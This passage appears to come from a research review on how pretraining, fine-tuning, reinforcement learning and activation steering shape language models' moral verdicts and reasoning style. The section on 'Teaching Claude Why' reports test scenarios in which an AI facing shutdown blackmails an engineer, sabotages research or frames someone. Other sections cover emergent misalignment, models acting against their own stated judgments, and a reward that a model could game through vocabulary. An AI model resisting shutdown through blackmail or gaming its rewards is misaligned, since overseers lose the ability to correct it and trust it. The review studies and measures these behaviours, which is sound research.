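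SFT changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Llama 3 3B became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, became more supportive of immigration, by 0.15. Neither dataset was created to teach values, but each leaned the same way as the model trained on it: 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

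The researchers then applied three methods of preference optimisation, using two popular preference datasets. They report that this caused "minimal to no" drift from the stances that SFT had set, but some of the shifts they measured were larger. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 under PPO, which uses a separate reward model, and by 0.27 under SimPO, a simpler method. Both exceed the 0.15 that the researchers count as a real effect of SFT on Alpaca. DPO raised support on that topic by only 0.01.

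Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the data limited the drift, because the preferred and rejected answers in ordinary datasets differ more in tone and length than in values. To test this, they created pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalises a model for moving away from its SFT version, and weakening the penalty allowed more drift.

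Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's stances a great deal if the data contrast them clearly. The modest effects that Samway and colleagues found for DPO may likewise be due more to the datasets than to the method.

Bhatia and colleagues found that instruction data strongly affected models' stances, whereas Itzhak and colleagues found that it affected cognitive biases less than pretraining did. One possible reason is that instruction data contains many direct answers about immigration, which a model can imitate, but few that openly endorse the certainty effect. Moral reasoning style could resemble either stances or biases in this respect. Training examples may state a verdict on assisted suicide outright, but a preference for inaction is a pattern across verdicts that need not be stated in any single example. Neither team tested moral dilemmas of this kind, and Bhatia and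 colleagues did not study pretraining.

### One pretrained model, two recipes

Better evidence on conduct comes from a case where two developers fine-tuned the same pretrained model. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether models act on their own moral judgments. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can enter the true average waiting time of 38 minutes, or enter 29 and secure a bonus that will pay for three jobs. Reblitz-Richardson asked each model which option the administrator should choose and, in a separate call, had it choose as the administrator.

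OLMo-3 7B judged that the administrator should enter the true figure, but entered the false one in 20 of 32 runs. In scenarios selected because it had shown some inclination to break the rule, it took the action it had judged to be wrong about 19% of the time, compared with 10% when the scenario contained no incentive. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B also showed a gap between judgment and action. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same pretrained Llama weights, had no detectable gap, so the difference between these two models must come from what their developers did after pretraining.

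In OLMo-3, the gap was already present after SFT, and later stages changed it little. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a similar result in larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released ones. The two sets scored much the same on tests that included alignment dilemmas, in which another model judged whether they had made the wrong decision. The researchers warn against extending the result to other model families, and they credit the combination of pretraining and SFT because the experiment does not separate the two.

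### What a comparison of checkpoints can show

If researchers ask a model a question in the same way before and after a training stage and its verdicts differ, the stage caused the difference. But a stage combines a dataset, a training method and an output format, and the comparison does not show which was responsible. Only the data varied across the twelve Tülu runs, so differences between their verdicts can be attributed to the data.

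Chance is another problem because Samway and colleagues had only one DPO version of Tülu 3 70B, and nobody knows how much its gap would change if the developer repeated the training. Itzhak and colleagues repeated their training and averaged three runs, but the bias scores still correlated only moderately with those of the developers' original models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Differences in the training setup may explain some of that mismatch. A shift of 0.05 in a single run is weak evidence that DPO changes moral reasons in any particular direction.

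Comparisons with a pretrained model are harder still, because it has not been trained to use the conversation format that chat models use. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing this format from OLMo-3 and Tülu 3, without changing their weights, reversed the gap between judgment and action in scenarios with no incentive. A researcher who tested a pretrained model with plain text and its chat version with a conversation could easily mistake an effect of format for an effect of training.

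Examining a model's internal activity avoids part of this problem. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* did this for seven pretrained models and found all five of Haidt's moral concerns already distinguishable in each. This shows that pretraining supplies the distinctions but not that it supplies the leaning, because a model can tell loyalty from fairness without favouring either.

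Tracing answers back to training text does not settle which stage produces the pattern either. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched OLMo 2 32B's training data for passages that matched its moral answers in English, and found that 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from SFT and preference data. But the pretraining data is larger than the later data by far more than that ratio, so the later data is over-represented among the matches. The matches also occurred mainly in explanations rather than final decisions.

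### Why a late origin need not mean an easy removal

If SFT introduces an unwanted pattern, retraining without the examples that display it may not remove it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that such filtering often works "surprisingly poorly". The traits examined in Gemini included negative emotion and confusion about dates, not moral verdicts. But a preference for inaction could be at least as hard to filter out, because an answer that advises someone to stay in a job looks unobjectionable on its own, and the bias is visible only across many answers.

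Replacing the data may not help much either if the pretrained model determines the direction of a bias, as it did in most of the versions that Itzhak and colleagues trained on swapped datasets. Later preference training also had a limited effect when Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to favour answers opposing immigration, which the SFT model rarely gave. The model shifted only partway towards opposition and did not adopt it as its main stance. DPO had the most effect where it reinforced a stance the model already expressed.

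The right fine-tuning data may still suppress a pattern that first appeared in pretraining, so researchers cannot infer how hard a pattern is to change from the stage at which it appeared. They have to measure that by trying to change it.

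## Whether targeted fine-tuning changes the style beyond the trained cases

Fine-tuning counts as changing a model's moral reasoning style only if the new pattern also appears in dilemmas outside the training set. The evidence is stronger when those dilemmas differ more from the trained ones. Researchers have trained models on dilemmas similar to the test cases, economic games, advice to users, and fiction.

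### Training a small model in three theories

An and Du made the most direct attempt. They took 680 high-ambiguity scenarios from MoralChoice, each with two possible actions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which action would be favoured by utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which asks what a choice would show about a person's character. They gave Claude instructions and examples for each theory, and it reasoned through each scenario on that theory's terms before picking an action. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. Claude chose to kill the soldier when reasoning as a utilitarian but refused under the other two theories.

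The labels therefore reflect one model's interpretation of each theory. Human annotators had judged the scenarios ambiguous, but An and Du don't describe any human check of the labels. A utilitarian could well argue against killing the soldier, for example because an army that kills the wounded encourages its enemies to do the same.

In most scenarios all three theories favoured the same action, so a model's choice there would not show which theory it followed. An and Du kept the 171 scenarios where the theories disagreed, trained on the first 119 and tested on the last 50.

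The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning from all three theories taught it to write out its thinking before a decision. Three copies then went through reinforcement learning, one for each theory. At each step, the model wrote four answers to a dilemma, a program scored them, and training made answers above the group's average more likely. The test prompts asked for the most appropriate action without naming a theory.

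An answer earned 3 points for choosing the action the theory favours, lost 1 point for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

| Answer | Points for the verdict | Points for vocabulary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured action, seven listed words | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Favoured action, no listed words | 3 | 0 | 3 |
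| Other action, seven listed words | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Other action, no listed words | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unclear choice, seven listed words | −3 | 2 | −1 |

An and Du capped the vocabulary points so that a model could not gain by pairing the right words with the wrong verdict. Under the cap, an answer that chooses the favoured action and uses no listed words still outscores one that chooses the other action and uses seven. But listed words add points even when they have nothing to do with the choice. And because training compares each answer with the others in its group, the points for the verdict cancel out whenever all four answers choose the same action. Training then favours the answer with the most listed words, even if all four verdicts are wrong.

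The table gives each copy's best score on the 50 test dilemmas. The three scores in each row add up to 1.

| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Trained on virtue ethics | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

The utilitarian copy improved until training ended at step 150. The deontological copy peaked at step 75 and then declined, and the virtue copy never exceeded its starting score.

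### What a score of 0.964 means

A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian action in 96.4% of the dilemmas. An and Du start with a raw score for each theory, which is close to the share of dilemmas where the model picks the action that theory favours. They then convert the three raw scores with a softmax function:

reported score for theory f = exp(s_f/τ) / Σ exp(s_g/τ), summed over all three theories g

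Here s is a raw score and τ, the temperature, controls how much the function magnifies differences. An and Du do not state the temperature they used, but their results put a limit on it. Dividing one reported score by another leaves only the gap between their raw scores:

raw gap = τ × ln(reported score 1 / reported score 2)

For the utilitarian copy, ln(0.964/0.014) is 4.23. Raw scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between them cannot exceed 1, and τ is at most 1/4.23, or about 0.24. The next table shows the raw gaps that the published scores would imply at this limit and at two lower temperatures.

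| Lead in the reported scores | Raw gap if τ = 0.236 | if τ = 0.1 | if τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian copy: utilitarianism over deontology | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Deontological copy: deontology over utilitarianism | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Before reinforcement learning: virtue over either rival | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Reaching the limit itself is unlikely, because utilitarianism and deontology would have to favour different actions in all 50 dilemmas and the model would have to side with utilitarianism every time.

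An and Du describe the original model as strongly biased towards virtue ethics. The raw lead for virtue ethics was at most 0.25, or about twelve dilemmas out of 50, and could have been as small as two or three dilemmas. They suggest the bias came from the pretraining text, but they probably measured it after the SFT round, which included reasoning Claude had written for every theory.

They also suggest that this bias is why further training on virtue ethics did not help. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the model still had room to improve. In these dilemmas, any choice agrees with at most two of the three theories, so the three raw scores cannot add up to more than 2. If virtue ethics led both rivals by 0.25, its raw score was at most 0.83, which leaves at least eight or nine dilemmas in which the model did not choose the action virtue ethics favors.

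The rise from 0.207 to 0.657 overstates the deontological result. The deontological copy's raw lead over utilitarianism was at most 0.21, or about eleven dilemmas. An and Du also chose its best checkpoint by its scores on the test dilemmas, which favours a chance high score in a noisy run. A fair choice would have required a separate set of dilemmas. This selection problem does not affect the utilitarian copy, whose best score came at the last step.

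### A shortcut that would score almost as well

The utilitarian copy changed its choices on dilemmas it had not seen. It is less clear that it learned utilitarianism, because it could have fit the dataset by learning something easier.

Across the 680 scenarios, utilitarianism favours the first action in 58.5% of cases and deontology in 74.7%, a difference of 110 scenarios. This difference comes entirely from the 171 scenarios where the two theories favour different actions. On those 171, a model that always chose the second action would therefore match the utilitarian label more often than the deontological one by 110/171, or 64 percentage points. By the same reasoning, it would match the utilitarian label more often than the virtue label by 51 points where those two disagree.

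These leads resemble the published ones. The utilitarian copy's raw lead over deontology was 1.12 times its lead over virtue, whatever the temperature, and the ratio would be 1.25 for a model that always chose the second action. At a temperature of 0.15, such a model would get a utilitarian score of about 0.95, so the score could not have revealed whether the copy took the shortcut. The resemblance doesn't show that it did, because a model that really reasoned as a utilitarian might produce similar figures, and the 50 test dilemmas could have a different mix from the full 171.

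The order of the options may directly affect the model's answers. In the test prompt An and Du print, option A is to refuse to help with a suicide and option B is to help, and they do not mention swapping the two. Even with the order shuffled, a model could learn to prefer acting over refusing. In each scenario they quote, the second action is the drastic one, such as killing a wounded soldier or shooting an armed abuser.

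The opposite shortcut, always choosing the first action, would put deontology far ahead of utilitarianism and only slightly ahead of virtue ethics. In the deontological copy, deontology's lead over virtue ethics was larger than its lead over utilitarianism, so the copy must have learned something more specific than this shortcut, even though it scored lower.

An and Du call their test "out-of-distribution", by which they mean only that no scenario appears in both training and testing. The 50 test dilemmas come from the same collection as the 119 used in training and present the same kind of choice between two actions, and the same model labelled both sets. The test can rule out memorised answers, but it provides little evidence about whether the fine-tuned copy would approve of pushing the man off the footbridge, or give utilitarian advice to someone who described a problem without listing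 any options.

The experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had never been through ordinary chat training. Cheung and colleagues attribute omission bias to that training, and Singh and colleagues attribute harm avoidance to it. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can give a lightly trained model a new pattern of verdicts, but it does not test whether the same method could overcome a default that chat training had already put in place. The trained-disposition and adjustable-setting views differ on that question.

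### Moral preferences learned from games

Before An and Du, researchers had mostly trained moral preferences in games such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting in any one round, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Researchers wrote moral values into the reward, so that a model earned points for a high combined payoff, for example, or for not defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Some of the strategies carried over to other simple games with a similar structure, and the same training could make a model drop a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. An and Du object that the training was long and the new games were so similar to the old one that it is hard to call this generalisation, but much the same objection applies to their own test dilemmas.

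A more distant transfer is the subject of Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on solved examples of economic games, without any moral dilemmas. One version learned the choices of *homo economicus*, who maximises their own payoff. The other learned those of *homo moralis*, who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Economists usually write this second preference as a weighted sum. In its simplest form:

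value of a choice = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if both players chose the same

Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Against a partner who cooperates, *homo economicus* (κ = 0) defects, because 5 is more than 3. *Homo moralis* with κ = 0.6 cooperates, because cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth only 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6.

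Lu and colleagues then asked both versions about self-driving cars that must choose whom to save, and both consistently endorsed saving more lives. This is poor evidence of transfer. The two versions agreed even though they had learned different preferences, and the original GPT-4o already endorsed pulling the lever every time Himmelreich described the case in full.

The versions gave different answers when Lu and colleagues asked whether they would buy a car that saves the greater number of people. The self-interested version's stated willingness to buy one fell when family members would be at risk inside it. The moral version gave the same answer whoever the passengers were, and the original GPT-4o's answers tended to put others ahead of itself even when the personal stakes were high. Training on abstract payoffs in games therefore changed answers about life and death, at least where the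 question involved a personal stake, as the games do.

Lu and colleagues describe the moral version's rule as Kantian, but that version did not give the deontological answer. *Homo moralis* still compares payoffs while imagining that everyone makes the same choice. A person who might end up in either group of pedestrians would do best if every car saved the larger group. Training a model on "Kantian" games would therefore probably not make it refuse to kill.

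The training also made the model less sensitive to how a prompt was worded. In a simulated market with two sellers, Lu and colleagues used one prompt that nudged the sellers towards keeping prices high and another that stressed competition. Switching between the prompts changed the original GPT-4o's prices most, the self-interested version's less and the moral version's least. Under the competitive prompt, the moral version set prices below the level expected of self-interested competitors. The result suggests that fine-tuning can make behaviour steadier as well as different, although setting prices is not a moral dilemma in the sense used elsewhere in this literature.

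### Training on actions and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the fullest comparison of narrow and broad training. The training was meant to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where the model is an agent with a goal. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a way to blackmail the engineer. Others give it a reason to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

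To train the model on similar dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. For another version of the dataset, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to be honest or to work within established rules, and its answers discussed the ethics of the situation instead of simply ignoring the temptation. They deleted those instructions before training. In a third dataset, a user rather than the model faces an ethical problem, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the model gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

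| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues found that fine-tuning on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation removed only a third of the misbehaviour, while examples that also gave good reasons removed most of it. The results were similar when they cut the datasets to the same number of transcripts, so dataset size does not explain the difference.

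The advice data did as well as a dataset 28 times its size, although its examples did not resemble the test. The model trained on it also did best on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct. Training on the look-alike dilemmas lowered the misconduct score on the test but did not improve audit results as much, so a developer who checked only the test would have thought the problem was solved.

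Released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the look-alike dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the broader training instead. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it the action. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step misbehaviour rose to 19%. But the rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

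In Anthropic's experiment, training a model to give good advice about other people's dilemmas also changed how it acted in its own dilemmas. This is notable because a model's advice can differ from its actions, as it did in OLMo-3.

These tests measure misconduct, not moral reasoning style. Nearly every ethical theory condemns blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, so a model could stop doing it without becoming more or less utilitarian. The transcripts offer slight evidence that the style changed too. Before the advice training, one answer treated blackmail as an "ethical gray area" and justified it by the importance of the model's goal. Afterwards, an answer to the same dilemma held that a good goal "doesn't justify any means to achieve it", which is closer to deontology. Two selected transcripts cannot establish a trend, but anyone with the models could check for one by comparing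 their answers to ordinary moral dilemmas before and after the training.

### When a narrow change spreads

Narrow training sometimes changes a model's behaviour far beyond the intended cases. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when the trained behaviour is bad. For example, a model trained to write insecure code can then behave badly in unrelated conversations. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a podcast interview that more capable models are more vulnerable to the effect. His leading explanation is that fine-tuning sometimes changes the character the model plays. A model that has learned to give people unsafe code without comment may come to play someone who doesn't care about them.

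This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, where training on a large set of good examples hardly changed behavior beyond the trained cases. Both results could be explained if training has broad effects only when the examples suggest that the model has a different character, though neither source tests this. A chat model is usually well behaved already, so another transcript in which it declines to blackmail someone fits its present character, while one in which it behaves badly does not. Good examples may need to show the reasons for the conduct before they add any new information about the model's character.

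If that is right, a model trained only on verdicts that endorse sacrifices might become callous, because approval of pushing the man fits both an impartial utilitarian and someone who cares about none of the six people. The questionnaire that Marraffini and colleagues used could distinguish the two, since a callous model should score high on instrumental harm but not on impartial beneficence. An and Du report only how often their utilitarian copy's verdicts match the labels, which doesn't show whether it became impartial or callous.

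The same fine-tuning examples can also generalize differently depending on what a model learned before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles they were supposed to follow, between pretraining and fine-tuning. Two models trained on documents about different principles could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning.

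Moral philosophy gives a reason to expect this, since any finite set of verdicts fits more than one theory. A model trained to approve of pulling the lever in the trolley problem could be learning that it should minimise deaths, or that killing is permissible as a side effect but not as a means. The training examples fit both principles, so which one the model learns must depend on something it already has. The finding counts against a simple version of the adjustable-setting view, on which anyone who wants a utilitarian model only needs enough utilitarian examples. It fits better with a version in which developers also control the earlier stages of training.

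Anthropic's later experience has been mixed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement of the team's plans dated 3 December, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary of experience rather than an experimental result, but it comes from people who can examine the models' internals, and it concerns the company's own training. It came seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their more successful methods. The two accounts are compatible because the methods that worked were exceptions in a series of attempts and worked on a particular kind of misconduct.

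Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This ability makes it harder to judge whether fine-tuning has changed how a model reasons or only how it writes. A reward for theory-specific vocabulary, like An and Du's, depends only on what the model writes.

### Whether the change lasts

A fine-tuned style could spread to new dilemmas and still disappear once training moves on to something else. In An and Du's experiment, the copy of the model trained on deontological examples lost some of its gains after step 75, while that training was still under way. This shows that a moral pattern can peak and weaken within 150 steps, but An and Du suspect overfitting or instability, so it does not show a return to an earlier disposition. The utilitarian copy was at its best when training stopped, so whether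 it would have declined later is unknown.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of one stage of training persist through later stages. They started with a model the size of Claude Haiku that had not yet had chat training, and trained some copies on documents about Claude's constitution. They then trained all the copies to hold a conversation and put them through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The copies trained on the documents started out better behaved than the others and remained so throughout.

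The reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the documents, so it put no pressure on the models to revert. The conversation stage is more informative because, for one of the copies, it consisted mainly of ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming, with a little material about being helpful and harmless. The effect of the documents survived that stage. This comes close to testing whether new training replaces a disposition or only masks it, but the stage was short and included some moral content.

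A model can also fall back on an older pattern without further training, when its fine-tuning did not cover the situation. Kutasov and colleagues think this is why Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved. Its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in the blackmail test it worked alone with an email account. They argue that the model therefore treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it in the way its pretraining text suggested, with an AI that turns on its makers.

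Training a pretrained model on fiction about well-behaved AIs, none of it about blackmail, made the model safer in the tests with no change to its later chat training. A large set of such stories combined with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in the research-sabotage test when the prompt called the AI something other than Claude, which suggests that part of the effect of its safety training was tied to a character with that name. Even after training on the documents, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, as did Claude Opus 4.5.

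Moral reasoning style may be tied to a character in the same way. If so, a model fine-tuned to be utilitarian could return to its earlier verdicts when a prompt gives it another name or has it act as an agent instead of an adviser. Neither An and Du nor Kutasov and colleagues checked this for verdicts on moral dilemmas, and neither gave a model a new moral style and then trained it on unrelated material to see whether the old style returned. This second experiment would need little compute. The utilitarian copy took 150 training steps on a 4-billion-weight model. It could then be trained for a few hundred more steps on programming exercises and given the same 50 dilemmas, with the options in both orders, to test whether its verdicts had moved back towards the original ones.

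## Whether the style can be changed by editing a model's internal activity

Activation steering, which edits a model's internal activity, can be used to look for a moral reasoning style inside the model. If a single pattern of activity controlled which ethical theory a model reasons from, the style would be a real feature of the trained model, and anyone who could edit that pattern could adjust the style. The trained-disposition and adjustable-setting views would then both be partly right, and the no-stable-style view would be hard to defend.

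A model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, its activity at a given point in the text is a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a pattern across those numbers, and the activity's projection onto it measures how strongly the pattern is present. Steering adds some amount of the pattern to the activity or subtracts it.

### Finding a branch and blocking it

Yuan and colleagues looked for places where utilitarian and deontological processing separate in a language model. Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text, and a feed-forward network, whose units transform that information. The researchers first tested how well each head's output predicted the answers in ETHICS, a dataset of moral questions. The deontology questions ask whether an act is acceptable, and the utilitarianism questions ask which of two situations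 is more pleasant. The researchers counted a head as relevant to a theory if it predicted the answers to that theory's questions well enough, and many heads were relevant to both.

The researchers chose the feed-forward units by a different method. They took the direction that makes the model write the start of "utilitarianism" or "deontology" and selected the units whose weights aligned with it. A branch point is a layer where the two theories share at least one attention head but have different units. To block deontology there, the researchers recalculated the deontology-only units as if the shared heads were switched off, and left the rest of the layer unchanged.

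In Llama 2 7B, 25 of the 32 layers qualify, although the name suggests only a few critical junctions. The evidence that pathways diverge is also weak. In Llama, the selection rule assigns about 30% of the units in a layer to each theory. Two unrelated sets of that size would share about 9% of the layer's units by chance. These two share about 10%, so two words unrelated to ethics might have produced much the same split.

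Blocking still had large effects. The models judged 495 everyday conflicts from Reddit and named the theory behind each judgment. The table shows their average probability of writing "utilitarianism" rather than "deontology".

| Model | No edit | Deontology blocked | Utilitarianism blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna 7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

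With the first kind of block, on deontology, Vicuna wrote "utilitarianism" less often than it had with no edit. Yuan and colleagues call this response "milder", but it was the opposite of the expected change.

### Setting a chosen balance

Blocking provides only two settings. To get intermediate ones, the researchers recorded each model's activity under both blocks on thousands of other Reddit posts. They then used a technique from brain-wave analysis to find two directions, u and d, at each branch point. Activity along u varies most when deontology is blocked, relative to when utilitarianism is blocked, and the reverse is true for d. The difference between the two directions, a = d − u, serves as a scale from utilitarianism to deontology.

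A user chooses the share of each theory, α_U and α_D, which must add up to 1. Many edits to the activity h would produce the required projection on a. The smallest is:

edit = a × [ln(α_D/α_U)/k − a·h] / |a|²

Here k is a scaling constant, a·h is the current projection and |a|² is the squared length of a. Suppose k is 1, the user wants 80% utilitarianism, the current projection is 0.5 and the squared length is 2:

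coefficient = [ln(0.2/0.8) − 0.5]/2 = (−1.386 − 0.5)/2 ≈ −0.94

The edit subtracts 0.94 times a from the activity, which lowers the projection by about 1.89, from 0.5 to −1.386. This corresponds to an increase in the probability of utilitarianism from 38% to 80%, or odds of four to one.

The formula guarantees the projection of the edited activity, but only an experiment can show whether the model's text changes accordingly. The brain-wave technique compares how much activity varies along a line, which does not by itself determine which end is utilitarian.

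The researchers tried eleven targets, from 0% to 100% utilitarianism, and compared their method with three others. One steers the most predictive attention heads, another steers a single layer, and the third states the two percentages in the prompt. The table gives the average gap between the target and the result, calculated from the published deviations.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
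| Yuan and colleagues' edit | 2.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Steering the most predictive heads | 10.7 points | 16.0 points |
| Steering a single layer | 9.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Percentages in the prompt | 15.1 points | 17.4 points |

The gap for Yi was 8.6 points. Vicuna needed an extra step because the edit alone could not distinguish targets above 50% from those below. The researchers first blocked one branch, then made the finer adjustment.

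The comparison with prompting is not quite fair, because the prompt also told the model to "Break close cases in favor of the higher-weight framework". A model that obeyed would choose that framework nearly every time instead of matching the target mixture. Llama did so, writing "utilitarianism" about 99% of the time at a target of 80% and less than 1% of the time at a target of 20%. At the two extremes, prompting was almost exact in both models. Someone who wants answers in the terms of one theory can therefore ask for them in the prompt, while the edit is more useful for mixtures.

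The edits mostly preserved the models' general abilities. Scores on mathematics, trivia and translation between French and English changed little at most settings, but dropped noticeably in Vicuna and Yi when the target was close to 0% utilitarianism. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. Yuan and colleagues have not yet adapted the method to models whose attention heads share parts of their computation, which is a common design in newer models.

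### A different word or a different judgment

The prompt asked for a verdict ("Morally Acceptable" or "Morally Unacceptable"), then one sentence beginning "From a" and the name of a theory. The main measure is the probability of each name at that point. The edit could therefore change the label a model attaches to its verdict without changing the verdict. Yuan and colleagues do not report whether verdicts changed, and they say that their "decision points" concern the perspective a model reasons from, not its view of right and wrong. They also selected the feed-forward units for their link to the same words they later counted. An and Du's reward for theory-specific vocabulary raises a similar doubt about fine-tuning.

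The paper's human evaluation partly addresses this objection. Annotators read 100 outputs from Llama and 100 from Vicuna and judged whether each justification fitted the theory it named. 81% of Llama's justifications and 85% of Vicuna's did, so the models usually did more than insert a word. But a model writes the justification after the label and can tailor it to that label, and the annotators did not assess whether the verdict had changed.

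The effect also appears outside Reddit posts, on a second benchmark called DailyDilemmas. On 200 of its dilemmas, Llama scored 97% at a target of 100%, 54% at a target of 50% and below 1% at a target of 0%. Control was less smooth in the middle, where lowering the target from 50% to 40% cut the score from 54% to 23%. The score is based on counts of the same two words, so this result does not address the objection about vocabulary.

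A small test in an appendix shows that more than Llama's vocabulary changed. Llama chose between two principles without seeing the name of either theory. Option A was never to violate rights or duties, and option B was to maximise overall welfare even if that sometimes meant violating a right. At targets of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, Llama chose B in 88%, 60%, 35% and 13% of runs, respectively.

A preference for one letter could explain the result, because B always stood for welfare. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* found that steering along directions learned from ETHICS changed whether a model preferred A or B without making its ethical judgments more accurate. Swapping the letters assigned to the two principles would rule out a letter preference. Even then, endorsing a principle in general is much easier than applying it to the footbridge case. In CORDA,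 for example, models repeated a rule and then broke it.

### Two theories that share most of a direction

A stricter test compares the steering vector for one theory (the direction and amount to add to the model's internal activity) with the vector for its rival. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* reports this test on the same three small models that could argue like a Kantian or a utilitarian on request. The researchers recorded how a model's activity changed when a prompt asked for Kantian or utilitarian reasoning instead of a plain decision, and used the change for each theory as its steering vector.

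The vectors did not separate the theories as the prompts had. In the main experiment, a theory's own vector never outscored the rival theory's vector by as much as one twelfth of a point on the 0-to-1 scale, and the two sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers. Only 5% to 8% of a vector's squared length distinguished the theories, and most of the rest resembled a general request to apply some ethical theory. The same procedure separated an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so the failure was not simply a fault in the method.

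Yuan and colleagues try to avoid this problem by isolating what differs between the theories. In other experiments, steering along a direction of that kind at its natural strength recovered only about 10% of prompting's effect, no more than a random edit did. Stronger edits recovered 25% to 40% before the quality of the text fell too far. These experiments edited one layer of newer models, whereas Yuan and colleagues edited many layers of older ones, so both sets of results can be right. But the single-layer results make it unlikely that one direction at one layer governs the choice of theory. As with the prompting results, the scores don't cover the models' verdicts.

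### A record of past deeds

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) measured models' choices in *Echoes of Deeds*. Their benchmark, MoralLedger, gives the model a role, one past act and an unrelated decision. Human annotators rated each past act as good, neutral or bad. In one decision, a utility company has mistakenly credited Alex with €30, and Alex can return all, half or none of it. La Cava and Tagarelli tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

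A good act raised the probability of the most moral option in every model, by 0.3 to 9.7 percentage points compared with a neutral act, and the rise was statistically significant in five models. Bad acts had no significant effect on that probability in any model. A good act by somebody other than Alex still had a significant effect in three models, so consistency with Alex's character does not fully explain the result.

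La Cava and Tagarelli extracted a direction by subtracting a model's average activity after neutral acts from its average activity after good acts. They then added this direction to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the prompt mentioned only a neutral act. In one example, Gemma 2 2B plays Casey, who can hold a friend's place in a queue during a break.

| Edit | Helps for 30 minutes | Helps for 15 minutes | Does not help |
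|---|---|---|---|
| Direction subtracted | 1% | 15% | 84% |
| None | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Direction added | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The average effects were smaller. With the same strength used for all models, adding the direction raised the probability of the most moral option by up to 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16. In seven of the eight models, adding the direction had a larger effect than mentioning a good act in the prompt. A direction built from pleasant events with no moral content usually had a weaker effect, so pleasantness alone does not explain the results.

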